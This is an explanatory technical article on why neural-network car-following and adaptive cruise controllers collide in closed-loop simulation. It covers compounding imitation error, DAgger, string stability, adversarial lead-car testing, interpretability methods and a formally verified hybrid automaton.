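### Testing the obvious explanations

The DDPG controller is also a neural network, with the same inputs, and it had no collisions in about 12,100 test events, so neural networks are not inherently unsuited to the task. Hand-written formulas can also cause collisions. *Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion* (2025) simulated 60 recorded sequences and found that the IDM and two other formulas with a built-in minimum distance never collided. The optimal-velocity model and the full velocity difference model, which lack such a limit, caused collisions in two of the sequences.

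The IDM's own collision record also depends on its settings. In a pilot run for *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk*, the default IDM never hit the lead car, even when that car braked, because it kept very large gaps. The study had to include more aggressive settings to produce realistic short gaps.

A lack of data alone doesn't explain the differences in collision rates. DAS1 has more than eight times as many events as NGSIM, yet both supervised networks crashed far more often on it. The datasets also differ in speed, gaps and traffic, so this comparison doesn't rule out overfitting. Measuring overfitting would require the training errors alongside the published test errors.

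New roads or drivers probably don't explain these collisions, because the training and test events come from a random split of the same source. The same drivers may appear in both sets.

Training on the wrong quantity is a more plausible fault. Shahid and Fleming found that LSTMs trained on acceleration predicted it well but predicted speed and gap poorly, because the errors accumulate over time. Their LSTMs predicted all three quantities best when trained on the gap. However, training on the gap does not prevent collisions by itself, since FollowNet's plain network and LSTM were already trained that way.

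DDPG's reward differs in a more important way. At each time step the network earns

max(−log(relative error in the gap), 1)

and a collision brings a penalty and ends the simulated trip. With a natural logarithm, any gap that is wrong by more than about 37% earns the same reward of 1. A follower that falls far behind thus loses nothing more by falling further, while one that crashes loses the reward for all the remaining steps. This fits the results: on every dataset DDPG's error was at least 1.6 times that of either supervised network, yet it never crashed.

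So the training objective matters, although FollowNet does not show which part of it does. Unlike the supervised networks, DDPG learns by trial, with a penalty for collisions and a reward for surviving each step. Chen and colleagues changed an earlier reward because it did not work on all the datasets, but a proper test would require training the same network with and without each of these three features.

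The zero-collision result also has limits. The 1,881 HighD events amount to less than eight hours of following, and zero collisions in that many events is still consistent with a rate of up to 1.6 per thousand. That bound applies only to lead cars that behave like the recorded ones. The controller was also extremely jerky. Its acceleration on HighD changed at an average of 33 m/s³, or 3.3 m/s² every tenth of a second, compared with 0.04 m/s³ for the LSTM. A real car's acceleration lags behind the command, so the car could not follow such commands closely, and the collision-free result may not hold outside simulation.

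The supervised networks collided more often in longer events. Chen and colleagues repeated the HighD test with 30-second events and describe the outcome as similar, but the LSTM's collision rate rose from 3.7 to 71 per thousand events (14 collisions in 197 events), and the plain network's rose from 40 to 86. The other three models again had no collisions. If the risk per second were constant, doubling the duration would only about double the collision rate, and the LSTM's rose far more than that. However, the longer events are a different and much smaller sample, so duration may not fully explain the increase.

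### New roads, drivers and vehicles

FollowNet does not test any model on a dataset other than the one it was trained on. Chen and colleagues listed such tests as future work in an earlier version of the paper.

Qin and colleagues studied generalisation directly, using 400 periods of car-following that total about ten hours. The data came from drone videos of Chinese urban expressways and from OpenACC, a set of motorway experiments with human drivers and commercial ACC systems. In their model, a convolutional network (CNN) slides one small set of weights along the recent time steps to pick out patterns, and an LSTM then uses the result to predict the follower's speed.

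The CNN-LSTM was the most accurate of the models Qin and colleagues compared. On the expressway periods its mean squared speed error was 0.084 (m/s)², against 0.135 for the LSTM and 0.35 for the IDM. On OpenACC the figures were 0.66, 1.48 and 2.68. Qin and colleagues pooled the two sources and chose 70% of the periods at random for training, so both kinds of road appeared in the training data. Their result is evidence that one network can represent two kinds of traffic after training on both, but they did not test the network on an unfamiliar source. They could have done so by training on the expressways alone and testing on OpenACC.

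They report no collision counts either. All of their models sometimes failed to keep the safe distance they defined, and they call combining safety with deep learning an urgent open problem.

In *SSP-DMGTimeNet*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model on HighD to predict the motion of five cars in a row, then tested it without adjustment on a different source, two American roads from NGSIM. On HighD, speed disturbances grew along the row beyond a set tolerance in 0.65% of its predictions. On the American roads the figure was about 4%, even though the training penalised such growth. The model predicts traffic and does not control a car, so these figures concern realism more than safety.

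In *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models*, a different group, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), counted collisions. They trained each model on one of three sources (NGSIM I-80, NGSIM US-101 and HighD) and tested it on all three. The models included a plain network, the IDM, and a physics-informed network, whose training also uses the IDM as a guide. The table gives the weighted average error in the gap over the three tests and the total number of collisions.

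| Training source | Plain network | Physics-informed network | IDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM I-80 | 7.7 m, 149 collisions | 9.3 m, 108 collisions | 6.2 m, none |
| NGSIM US-101 | 8.1 m, 127 collisions | 7.4 m, 76 collisions | 13.6 m, none |
| HighD | 11.4 m, 249 collisions | 8.5 m, 162 collisions | 11.9 m, none |

Testing the IDM on a different road from the one it was fitted to made it less accurate but caused no collisions. An IDM fitted to I-80 and tested on HighD had a 37% higher error than one fitted to HighD. The IDM trained on US-101 was the least accurate of all nine models, but it never crashed.

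It is harder to tell how much the change of data source contributed to the networks' collisions. The collision totals include tests on the training source, where FollowNet suggests that networks also crash, and they are reported without the number of simulated trips. HighD also records 25 times a second and NGSIM 10 times, and Wang and colleagues say this difference contributed to the loss of performance. Part of the apparent shift may therefore come from the recording equipment rather than from the drivers or the road.

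Wang and colleagues also trained networks without recorded trips. They generated 10,000 combinations of speed, gap and relative speed and asked a large language model, DeepSeek V2.5, five times for a suitable acceleration in each. The main versions of the resulting network were trained on the answer chosen by majority vote. The simplest version was trained on every answer, with no extra constraints. None of the five versions had a collision on any of the three datasets. The best had an average error of 5.6 m, lower than that of any model in the table.

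This is further evidence against blaming neural networks as such, and it suggests that covering more of the possible situations helps. It does not isolate that effect, because the accelerations also came from a different teacher, which was instructed to maintain safety. The ranges for the generated situations were informed by the same three datasets later used for testing, so the test data were not entirely unfamiliar. The relative speed in the generated situations never exceeds 5 m/s. A car approaching a stationary queue at 30 m/s closes six times as fast, and neither the generated situations nor the zero collisions show how the network would respond.

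## Why do small prediction errors matter more once the controller drives?

An open-loop test feeds the network recorded inputs and compares each acceleration it outputs with the recorded one, so an error at one moment has no effect on the next input. In a closed-loop test, the network drives a real or simulated car, and every acceleration changes the speed and gap that it receives next. All of FollowNet's collisions happened in closed loop.

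The same network can have a much larger error over a whole trajectory than for a single step. *Learning a Safety Verifiable Adaptive Cruise Controller from Human Driving Data* (Lin, Verwer and Dolan, 2019) compared a plain network with human drivers and found an error of 0.0408 for a single step but 0.3451 over whole trajectories.

### From one error to the next input

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s, 40 m behind a lead car at the same speed. The right acceleration is zero, but the network outputs 0.1 m/s², about a hundredth of the acceleration of gravity. A tenth of a second later, the car's speed is 30.01 m/s and the gap has barely changed. From then on the extra speed shortens the gap. If the network repeats the error at every step and nothing corrects it,

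gap lost = ½ · 0.1 · t²

The car is 5 m too close after 10 seconds and 20 m too close after 20 seconds. By then it is travelling at 32 m/s with a 20 m gap, and its time headway has fallen from 1.33 to 0.63 seconds. It hits the lead car after about 28 seconds.

Because the network's driving affects its later inputs, those inputs may also be unlike anything in the training data. If the recorded drivers rarely followed at 0.63 seconds, training did little to make the network accurate there, and its error may now be much larger than 0.1 m/s². *A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) says this violates a standard assumption in machine learning, that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution.

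Wu and Work saw this happen with their simulated ring of cars. Their two generic networks, one wide and one deep, had mean squared errors of about 0.012 on the training states. On states sampled evenly from a much wider range, the errors were 11.1 and 5.1, respectively. When these networks drove the simulated cars, the cars drifted from the true motion and failed to reproduce its stop-and-go waves. Two other networks, with a structure borrowed from the classical rule, did reproduce the waves. Wu and Work attribute this to those networks' ability to correct small deviations.

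### When feedback corrects the error

Most controllers do respond when the gap shrinks. The simplest that does so is a linear follower,

a = −p·Δv + q·(s − D)

where D is the desired gap. The speed gain p sets how strongly the car reacts to closing speed, and the gap gain q sets how strongly it reacts to being too close or too far back. Lin and colleagues fitted a formula of this kind to human driving and got p = 0.0425 per second and q = 0.0051 per s².

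Now add the same error of 0.1 m/s² to the output. The car stops drifting once the two speeds match and the acceleration is zero, which requires

q·(s − D) + 0.1 = 0, so s = D − 0.1/q

With the human-like gain, the car settles 0.1/0.0051, or about 20 m, too close. With a gap gain of 0.1 per s², it settles only 1 m too close.

The weak gain also corrects errors slowly. If D is fixed at 40 m, the follower has lost 4.2 m after 10 seconds, barely less than the 5 m it would lose with no feedback, and 13 m after 20 seconds. The loss peaks at about 27 m after 46 seconds, then settles near 20 m. Raising the gap gain alone makes the car swing back and forth around its new position about every 20 seconds, and it takes a minute or more to settle. A larger speed gain, such as 0.6 per second, removes most of the swinging.

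Feedback can also make an error grow. Suppose a network has learned the wrong sign for the gap gain in some region with little data, so that it accelerates slightly as the gap shrinks. With q = −0.0051 and the same speed gain, any deviation eventually doubles about every 13 seconds. An engineer writing the linear formula would notice a wrong sign immediately. But a network's effective gains are slopes that vary across its inputs, and a low average error on recorded states doesn't guarantee that they have the right sign everywhere.

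### The quadratic bound

Imitation learning has a well-known theorem about how much an error can cost over a whole trip. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the original version, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restated it. Let T be the number of decisions in a trip, and let ε be the probability that the network's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Each decision has a cost between 0 and 1. Then

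network's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²·ε

The square comes from multiplying two factors of T. Over T decisions, the probability of leaving the expert's path is at most T·ε. After the first mistake, the network may be in states it has never seen, and in the worst case every remaining decision adds a loss of 1, for a total of at most T.

For example, suppose a network decides ten times a second and makes one mistake in 10,000 decisions. In a 15-second trip, T is 150 and the extra cost is at most 2.25. In a one-minute trip, T is 600 and the limit is 36. If mistakes had no consequences beyond their own step, the expected cost of a one-minute trip would rise by only 0.06. (This square has nothing to do with the one in ½·0.1·t², which comes from the physics of constant acceleration.)

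Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, meaning that some problems do reach this rate of growth. The bound describes the worst case, though, and a car that returns to normal following after each mistake stays far below it.

The theorem fits car-following poorly because it treats each action as either matching the expert's or not, while acceleration is continuous and a network almost never reproduces the human's value exactly. Strictly speaking, ε is then close to 1 and the bound is useless, since T² is more than the total penalty a trip could incur. Counting only errors above, say, 0.5 m/s² as mistakes doesn't solve the problem, because a constant error of 0.1 m/s² would never count and could still cause a crash.

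*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that, with continuous actions, error can grow exponentially with the length of the trip, even if the system being controlled is stable both by itself and under the expert. The growth comes from the feedback loop between that system and an imperfect copy of the expert. Expert data with good coverage avoids this growth, and preliminary evidence suggests that more complex policies may avoid it too. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also treats compounding error as a matter of stability, meaning how sensitive the motion is to small disturbances. The wrong-sign follower is a simple case of exponential growth, and the follower with a gap gain of 0.1 shows that a stable loop can keep the effect of a constant error small for as long as the car drives.

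### Collecting corrections where the network drives

The method that Ross and colleagues proposed, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), changes which states the training data contain. It works in rounds:

1. The expert drives, and the developer trains a first network on the recording.
2. That network drives, and the developer records the states it reaches, including the bad ones.
3. The expert supplies the action it would have taken in each of those states.
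4. The developer adds these examples to all the earlier ones, trains a new network on the whole set, and returns to step 2.

At the end, the developer keeps the network that does best on validation. In the biased example, the second round would include states with a gap of 20 m at 32 m/s, each labelled with the braking the expert would choose.

The bound changes because the error is now an average over the network's own states. Call it ε′, and let u be the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

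network's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + u·T·ε′

With u = 3, one mistake in 10,000 decisions and a one-minute trip, DAgger lowers the bound on the extra cost from 36 to 0.18. This comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, since ε′ covers harder states than ε and may well be larger. The guarantee that DAgger will find a network with a low ε′ requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, unlimited driving in each round, and a training loss that is strongly convex in the model's parameters. Neural networks generally don't meet the last condition.

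If an expert can recover from a wrong action within a few steps, u is a small constant. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the trip, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of T. Car-following has both kinds of state. A driver who is 5 m too close in steady traffic can ease off. But at 30 m/s, if the lead car brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower can manage only 4 m/s², the follower needs a gap of 37.5 m even if it responds instantly. If the network has let the gap fall to 30 m when the lead car brakes to a stop, no expert can avoid a crash by braking, so the correct label for that state doesn't help, and the useful corrections are those for earlier states.

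Someone also has to supply the labels. Ross and colleagues used a human to correct steering in a racing game and a near-optimal planner to correct play in Super Mario Bros. For car-following, a human would have to say what acceleration they would have chosen in a situation they did not drive into, which is hard to do accurately. A hand-written rule can label any number of states, but the network then copies the rule rather than people.

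Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, even without such corrections, the performance gap between the network and the expert often need not grow with the square of the trip's length. They studied plain imitation from recordings, trained with a logarithmic loss, which rewards the network for assigning high probability to the recorded actions. The gap grows only linearly if the expert always acts the same way in the same state and the network uses the same weights at every step. Without further assumptions, corrections collected online cannot improve on this. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, performance did not get worse as the task became longer.

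The result assumes that some setting of the network's weights reproduces the expert exactly. That is doubtful for a human driver, who may brake because of lights two cars ahead that are not among the network's three inputs. Human drivers also don't always act the same way in the same state, and for such experts Foster and colleagues found that quadratic growth is in general unavoidable, although a condition similar to a small u can remove it. Quadratic growth therefore depends on particular assumptions and training methods, and multiplying a car-following network's test error by T² is not a sound way to predict its crashes.

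### Delay, noise and rows of cars

The examples so far leave out the lag between a command and the car's response. The controller's three inputs don't include which earlier commands the car is still carrying out, so the car can move differently after two moments when those inputs are identical.

Delay matters most when several cars follow one another. A row of cars is string stable if a disturbance, such as a brief slowdown, shrinks as it passes from car to car, and string unstable if it grows. Let the linear follower's desired gap grow with its speed, with a desired headway of H seconds. Without delay, the row is string stable if

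H·p + H²·q/2 ≥ 1

With a headway of 1.5 seconds and the gains fitted to human driving, the left side is only 0.07. A speed wave that repeats every 88 seconds then grows by about two thirds at each car. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, the left side is 1.01 and the row is just stable.

The second follower is string stable with a delay of half a second between a measurement and the resulting acceleration, but not with a delay of one second. At the longer delay, each car still settles down by itself, but a wave that repeats every 6.6 seconds grows by about 36% per car and is more than four times as large after five cars. A test with one follower behind a recorded lead car would miss this growth. It would also miss a distribution shift that the controller itself causes, because cars at the back of such a row may face harder braking than any recorded lead car showed.

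Developers can try to learn the delay from data. *Feed-forward Neural Networks with Trainable Delay* (2020) describes a network whose delay is adjusted during training, and tests it on simulated and experimental data from a connected automated vehicle (one that receives data from other vehicles by radio). Ji and Orosz (2025), in *Trainable Delays in Time Delay Neural Networks for Learning Delayed Dynamics*, learn the delays and the nonlinear part of the motion at the same time. Both studies improve the model of how a car moves. An accurate model helps an engineer choose suitable gains, but if the car is string unstable, the model will reproduce that instability rather than remove it.

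Sensor errors enter the same loop. Random noise in the radar readings makes the acceleration jitter but largely averages out over time, while a constant offset persists. If the radar overstates the gap by 1 m, the linear follower settles 1 m too close, whatever its gains. Filtering reduces the jitter but adds delay. Averaging the last second of readings adds about half a second. If the car already has a half-second delay, the total is about one second, and the example follower starts to amplify waves.

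In *Multi-leader Adaptive Cruise Control Systems considering Sensor Measurement Uncertainties*, Ni (2022), then a master's student at Delft University of Technology, found a similar trade-off in simulation. Ni used reinforcement learning to train ACC controllers, some of which also measured the car two places ahead. With accurate measurements, the controllers were string stable, and measuring the second car improved both stability and comfort. Ni then added noise and compared two remedies. A Kalman filter, which estimates the true state from noisy readings and passes that estimate to the controller, kept string stability at the desired level, but the ride became uncomfortable when the noise was large. Recurrent networks gave a smoother ride but kept string stability only to a certain extent.

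Ni's results count against the idea that learning makes a controller string unstable. According to Ni, many field studies have found that ACC systems on sale do not guarantee string stability, and few if any of these systems use a learned controller. But Ni's thesis covers only one traffic disturbance, tested in a numerical simulation, and lists other disturbances, speed ranges and kinds of sensor error as open questions.

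### A lead car trained to cause collisions

Recorded lead cars don't respond to the follower's weaknesses. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) replaced them with a lead car controlled by a second neural network, the adversary. They trained the adversary by reinforcement learning and rewarded it for short headways, so over thousands of simulated drives it learned ways to make the follower crash.

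They tested two followers they had published earlier, both designed to keep a headway of 2 seconds. One had learned by imitating the simulator's built-in driver and the other by reinforcement learning. In the original tests, each had driven for ten simulated hours without a collision behind lead cars performing manually defined manoeuvres, including emergency ones. The imitation follower looked safer, since its headway never fell below 1.74 seconds, compared with 1.11 seconds for the other.

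Each adversarial drive lasted five minutes or until a collision. The lead car stayed within one of four speed ranges and could brake at up to 6 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s². The road could be slippery. Each follower faced 50,000 drives. The imitation follower crashed in 11,227 of them and the reinforcement-learning follower in 16.

The limits on the lead car were meant to make these collisions avoidable, and a rough calculation supports this for the range from 12 to 30 m/s, where the imitation follower crashed most. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s with a 60 m gap, and the lead car brakes at 6 m/s² down to 12 m/s. A follower that starts braking a second late, and can brake at only 3.9 m/s² because the road is slippery, would lose about 32 m of the gap. Even in the range from 17 to 30 m/s, where both followers had trained, the imitation follower crashed in 19% of drives, while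 the other follower never crashed.

The adversary exposed a fault in the imitation follower, which kept accelerating whenever its headway was above 2 seconds, even if the lead car was slowing down and the speeds were far apart. For example, a car at 30 m/s that is 70 m behind a lead car at 12 m/s has a headway of 2.3 seconds, so this follower would speed up even though, at the current speeds, it would hit the lead car in under four seconds. The adversary learned to get the follower to accelerate hard towards it, then brake as hard as its own limits allowed.

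The test shows that avoidable collisions exist and that ten collision-free hours failed to reveal them. The 11,227 collisions do not give a crash rate for the road, because the adversary repeated a behavior once it found that it caused collisions, and real lead cars don't search for such behaviors. The 16 collisions don't show that the other follower is nearly safe either, since a different adversary or a longer search might find more.

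Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021), in *ARC*, tried to repair the imitation follower by training it further while adversaries attacked it. As in DAgger, the network learned in states its own driving had produced, but no expert labelled them. Most versions penalised the network for departing from its original behaviour. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each retrained follower.

| Further training | Average headway in ordinary driving | Collisions in ordinary driving | Collisions per 2,500 drives with new adversaries |
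|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 s | 0 | 800 |
| One fixed adversary, no penalty | 21.08 s | 0 | 0 |
| One fixed adversary | 3.30 s | 55 | 2,490 |
| One adversary that keeps learning | 2.02 s | 0 | 1,150 |
| 5 adversaries that keep learning | 1.99 s | 0 | 456 |
| 10 | 1.99 s | 0 | 224 |
| 25 | 1.99 s | 0 | 78 |
| 50 | 1.99 s | 0 | 320 |

Training against a single adversary mostly made the follower worse, because it overfitted to that adversary and new ones exposed other weaknesses. The one version with no collisions avoided them by staying almost 600 m behind on average, which is useless for cruise control. Training against 25 adversaries cut collisions by about 90% without changing ordinary driving. Using 50 worked less well, possibly because total training stayed the same and each adversary got a smaller share. The best follower still crashed in about 3% of drives with new adversaries, and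 all the tests were in simulation.

### What "unpredictable" means

A trained feed-forward network is deterministic, although people often call learned controllers unpredictable. With the same weights and inputs, the network computes the same acceleration every time, apart from tiny rounding differences between processors. A recurrent network's output also depends on earlier inputs, but the same sequence of inputs gives the same output. If a tester replays a simulated collision with the same starting state, road and lead-car motion, the collision happens again.

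For safety purposes, a controller is unpredictable if engineers cannot say in advance what it will do in every situation it may meet. They can compute its response to any one situation, but they have no short rule that covers situations they have not tested. They also do not know how the lead car will move, so they cannot compute the one trip that will occur. One way to handle many possible trips at once is reachability analysis, which calculates a set containing every state the car could reach.

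Unpredictability in this sense depends on what the engineers know, so it can shrink even if the network doesn't change. Before the adversarial tests, engineers could not have told from the imitation follower's ten clean hours that it would accelerate towards a slowing car. Afterwards, an engineer who knew about the fault could describe a situation likely to cause a crash without running the network.

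## What can and cannot be learned by looking inside the network?

The imitation follower's fault was in its weights when training ended, but it took an adversary and thousands of simulated drives to expose it. The developers could have printed every weight before then. People still call such a network a black box, although the term normally means a device whose insides are hidden.

Here the term means that nobody can derive a rule from the weights that a person could check. *Additive-feature-attribution methods* (2024) contrasts such networks with Newton's second law. Anyone who reads F = ma knows that doubling the force doubles the acceleration, for any force and any mass. A network's formula is just as exact, but a person can't tell from reading it how the output will change with the inputs.

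In a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 96 neurons, the size of Wu and Work's wide network, each neuron switches on or off at a flat boundary in the space of speed, gap and closing speed. The 96 boundaries divide that space into at most 147,537 regions, and within each region the acceleration is a linear formula with four numbers. An engineer could list all of these formulas, but no reviewer could check the list against a requirement about headway. Individual weights don't reveal much either, because doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weight leaves every acceleration the same.

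A readable formula can have faults too, but they are easier to find. In the simple form of the IDM given earlier, the desired gap D becomes negative when the lead car pulls away fast enough. The formula squares D, which removes the minus sign. A car travelling at 30 m/s, 40 m behind a lead car travelling at 40 m/s, has a D of about −86 m and brakes at 3.1 m/s², although the gap is growing by 10 m every second. An engineer can see this fault in the equation and fix it by replacing a negative D with zero.

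### Plotting the response

If a network has only three inputs, an engineer can plot most of what it does. A response surface shows the commanded acceleration against gap and closing speed at a fixed speed. Steps of 1 m and 1 m/s, with gaps up to 150 m and speeds up to 33 m/s, give about 344,000 states, which an ordinary computer can evaluate in seconds.

In a three-input network, such a plot would show a fault like the imitation follower's. At 30 m/s, with a gap of 70 m and a closing speed of 18 m/s, the car needs to brake at 2.3 m/s² to avoid a collision, so a patch of positive acceleration around that point would be easy to see.

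The plot does not cover the space between its points. Suppose three of the network's neurons together add this to the acceleration:

10·max(0, s − 67.2) − 20·max(0, s − 67.5) + 10·max(0, s − 67.8)

The sum is 3 m/s² at a gap of 67.5 m and zero at every whole metre, so a plot in 1 m steps misses it. This fault would do little harm, because a car closing at 2 m/s crosses the affected band in about 0.3 seconds and gains less than 0.5 m/s. Wider faults matter more and are easier to detect, so a dense plot of a three-input network is good evidence about its outputs, though it isn't proof.

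Plotting stops working when the network has more inputs. A network that receives the last ten readings of all three quantities has 30 inputs. Testing just two values of each input would take about a billion evaluations, and the resulting 30-dimensional surface could not be visualized directly. Recurrent networks such as FollowNet's LSTM have the same problem because their memory makes the output depend on earlier readings too.

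### The signs of the slopes

Instead of looking at the accelerations themselves, an engineer can check how they change when one input changes and the others stay fixed. Three conditions seem reasonable for any follower:

- ∂a/∂v ≤ 0: a higher speed should not make the car accelerate more.
- ∂a/∂s ≥ 0: a larger gap should not make it brake harder.
- ∂a/∂Δv ≤ 0: a higher closing speed should not make it accelerate more.

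Li and colleagues call these rational driving constraints and take them from a 2011 paper by Wilson and Ward. The IDM breaks the third when D is negative.

Algebra can give the slopes of a readable model across a whole range of states. *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions* (2025) derives them separately for each driving regime, so each result covers every state in that regime. For a network, software applies the chain rule through the layers to compute the exact slope at one state. In a ReLU network, that slope holds throughout the surrounding region but can change abruptly at the region's boundary. In the three-neuron example, the added acceleration falls steeply as the gap grows from 67.5 to 67.8 m, so checking the slope only at whole metres would miss the drop.

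Li and colleagues checked the slopes of several networks at the time steps of their test data, about a minute of driving by a car with commercial ACC. With the ACC on its shortest gap setting, a plain LSTM broke the gap condition at about 60% of the steps, yet when it drove the simulated follower, it tracked the real car's gap with a typical error of 0.31 m. On the longest setting, the plain LSTM crashed. A physics-informed network broke some of the conditions on both settings but crashed on neither. A violation is a reason to investigate, but the number of violations is a poor predictor of crashes. One reason may be that a slope barely on the wrong side of zero counts the same as one far past it.

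Li and colleagues trained their own network with a penalty for wrong slopes. It had no violations, and they describe its safety guarantee as "complete". But the check covered only the recorded states, and even correct slopes everywhere would not rule out a collision. Wang and colleagues point out that slopes with the right signs guarantee local stability, meaning that a car slightly disturbed from steady following returns to it. They add that a model can be locally stable without the right signs.

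The linear rule from Lin and colleagues, here with its desired gap written out in full, has the right signs in every state:

a = −0.0425·Δv + 0.0051·(s − 22.37 − 0.1·v)

Suppose this follower is travelling at 33 m/s, its maximum speed, 150 m behind a lead car that holds a steady 22 m/s. It keeps its speed for about three seconds, starts to slow at a gap of about 117 m, and hits the lead car after 15 seconds with a closing speed of almost 8 m/s. The follower always reacts in the right direction but far too weakly, braking at less than 0.5 m/s² at impact.

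### Attribution

Feature attribution divides one output among the inputs. The most common version, SHAP (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations), comes from a method in game theory for sharing a payoff among players. SHAP starts from the network's average output over a reference set of states. It then reveals the actual inputs one at a time, in every possible order (six orders for three inputs), and credits each input with the average change it causes in the output.

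For a linear rule, each input's contribution is simple to calculate. Suppose the rule above has a fixed desired gap of 40 m, and the reference set has an average gap of 40 m and an average closing speed of zero. At a gap of 20 m and a closing speed of 5 m/s, the closing speed contributes −0.21 m/s² and the gap −0.10 m/s², for a total of −0.31 m/s². The contributions and the average output add up exactly to the model's output, a property that *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) calls local accuracy.

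The attribution is exact, but the two contributions don't show that the rule brakes too weakly. The car needs to brake at 0.63 m/s² to avoid a collision, twice what the rule commands. The contributions also depend on the reference set. If the average gap in that set is 25 m instead of 40 m, the gap's share of the total contribution falls from about 32% to 11%, even though the controller and the situation are the same.

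Attribution can help when engineers look at how each input's contribution varies. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), a study of a compressed-air system, plots each input's contribution against its value to judge whether the controller learned a physically plausible response. It also breaks down single decisions to examine edge cases. A similar plot for a cruise controller might show that the contribution of closing speed levels off above 10 m/s, which would be worth testing.

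Rankings of inputs are less useful for safety. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024) ranks a learned controller's inputs by their average absolute contribution over states recorded on the slalom section of one test path. A similar ranking for a cruise controller, computed from ordinary traffic, would mostly reflect steady following, so an input that matters only in emergency stops would rank near the bottom.

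### An automaton learned from human drivers

Instead of trying to interpret a network, a developer can train a model that people can read. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *MOHA*, did this with a hybrid automaton, which is a diagram of driving modes with rules for switching between them and an equation for the acceleration in each mode. They used recordings from the two NGSIM motorway sites, I-80 and US-101, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. Training has four steps:

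1. A clustering algorithm sorts the recorded combinations of speed, gap and relative speed into typical situations, ten of them in the published model. Each recording becomes a short string of letters and times. In one example, 275 readings shrink to five entries.
2. A second algorithm turns the strings into a diagram of states and transitions, merging states that lead to similar behaviour. One I-80 recording period gave 34 states.
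3. States that often occur in the same sequences are grouped into modes.
4. An optimiser fits a separate car-following formula to each mode.

People can read the result, unlike the 2,273 weights. One loop of four states corresponds to steady following at a short distance, and other loops correspond to medium and long distances. Another state represents a driver who has slowed down and is about to catch up, and the next transition depends on whether the slowing lasted more than about 3.7 seconds. However, according to the original paper, the model has no theoretical guarantee of safety, since it may have learned from poor drivers.

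Lin and colleagues then tested its safety with SpaceEx, a model checker that performs reachability analysis. If the set of reachable states contains no collision, the controller is safe within the model. They wrote a program that translates the automaton into a SpaceEx file of about 1,500 lines. The program converts the borders between the ten situations into linear inequalities without approximation. Where the training data lacked a transition, it adds one that returns the controller to its initial state. The model leaves out reaction time because SpaceEx cannot track a long history.

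The lead car travels at 22 to 33 m/s in the motorway setting and at 3 to 22 m/s in the urban setting. Both cars start 150 m apart, at any speed in that range, and can brake at up to 4 m/s². Within these limits, the lead car can slow down at any time, but it never accelerates.

The automaton alone failed in both settings. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to training data that contained no near-collisions. They added a brake state that applies full braking whenever the time headway falls below a threshold, for instance two seconds, and the automaton then passed in both settings. *Safety Verification of a Data-driven Adaptive Cruise Controller* (Lin, Verwer and Dolan, 2020), the conference version of the study, reports the same two results.

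They also measured how far each controller departed from human driving on the NGSIM test data. They tested the full automaton, a single-mode version of it, a feed-forward network and a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which sets the acceleration from the error in the gap and how fast that error is changing. Lower figures mean the controller drove more like the human.

| Controller | One step | Whole trajectory | One step, with brake state | Whole trajectory, with brake state |
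|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton, several modes | 0.0316 | 0.1083 | 0.0329 | 0.1037 |
| Automaton, one mode | 0.0317 | 0.1124 | 0.0329 | 0.1089 |
| PD controller | 0.0543 | 0.1387 | 0.0488 | 0.1391 |
| Neural network | 0.0408 | 0.3451 | 0.0423 | 0.2411 |

The brake state made the full automaton's ride rougher, raising its jerk over whole trajectories tenfold, from 0.0037 to 0.0373 m/s³. The human drivers' jerk was higher, at 0.0574 m/s³.

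### Where the guarantee came from

Lin and colleagues conclude that their results show "clear advantages" of explainable models over black boxes. But their safety results suggest that the safety came from the headway-triggered brake state. They also verified a random follower, which may choose any acceleration within the car's limits at any moment, and with that brake state it also passed in both settings.

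A random follower could, by chance, do anything another controller does. If it cannot crash with the brake state in place, neither can a neural network with the same brake and the same physical limits. The proof for the random follower therefore covers the network, although the safety results do not include it. The guarantee came from the brake state, so it would hold no matter how hard the controller was to interpret.

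The guarantee is also narrow, because the lead car in this motorway setting never goes below 22 m/s. The worst case is a follower at 33 m/s behind a lead car at 22 m/s. With a two-second threshold, the follower starts braking at a gap of 66 m and needs only 15 m of it to match the lead car's speed. Behind a stationary queue, it would need 136 m.

In the urban setting, a two-second threshold is slightly too short. A follower at 22 m/s behind a lead car at 3 m/s starts braking 44 m away but needs 45.1 m, so it would hit the lead car. Lin and colleagues suggest two seconds for motorways and don't give the urban threshold, which must have been at least 2.05 seconds for their result to hold.

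They also verified a more cautious trigger based on braking distance. At 33 m/s, it acts at a gap of 136 m, a headway of more than four seconds. They advise against it because such long gaps would cause poor following and traffic jams.

The automaton is more accurate than the network in this comparison, but the network used default settings from earlier work, while the PD controller was well tuned to NGSIM. The automaton's readable structure explains little of its lead, since the version with one mode, a single linear formula, does almost as well as the full one. In FollowNet, by contrast, networks followed the recorded gaps more closely than classical formulas did on most of the datasets.

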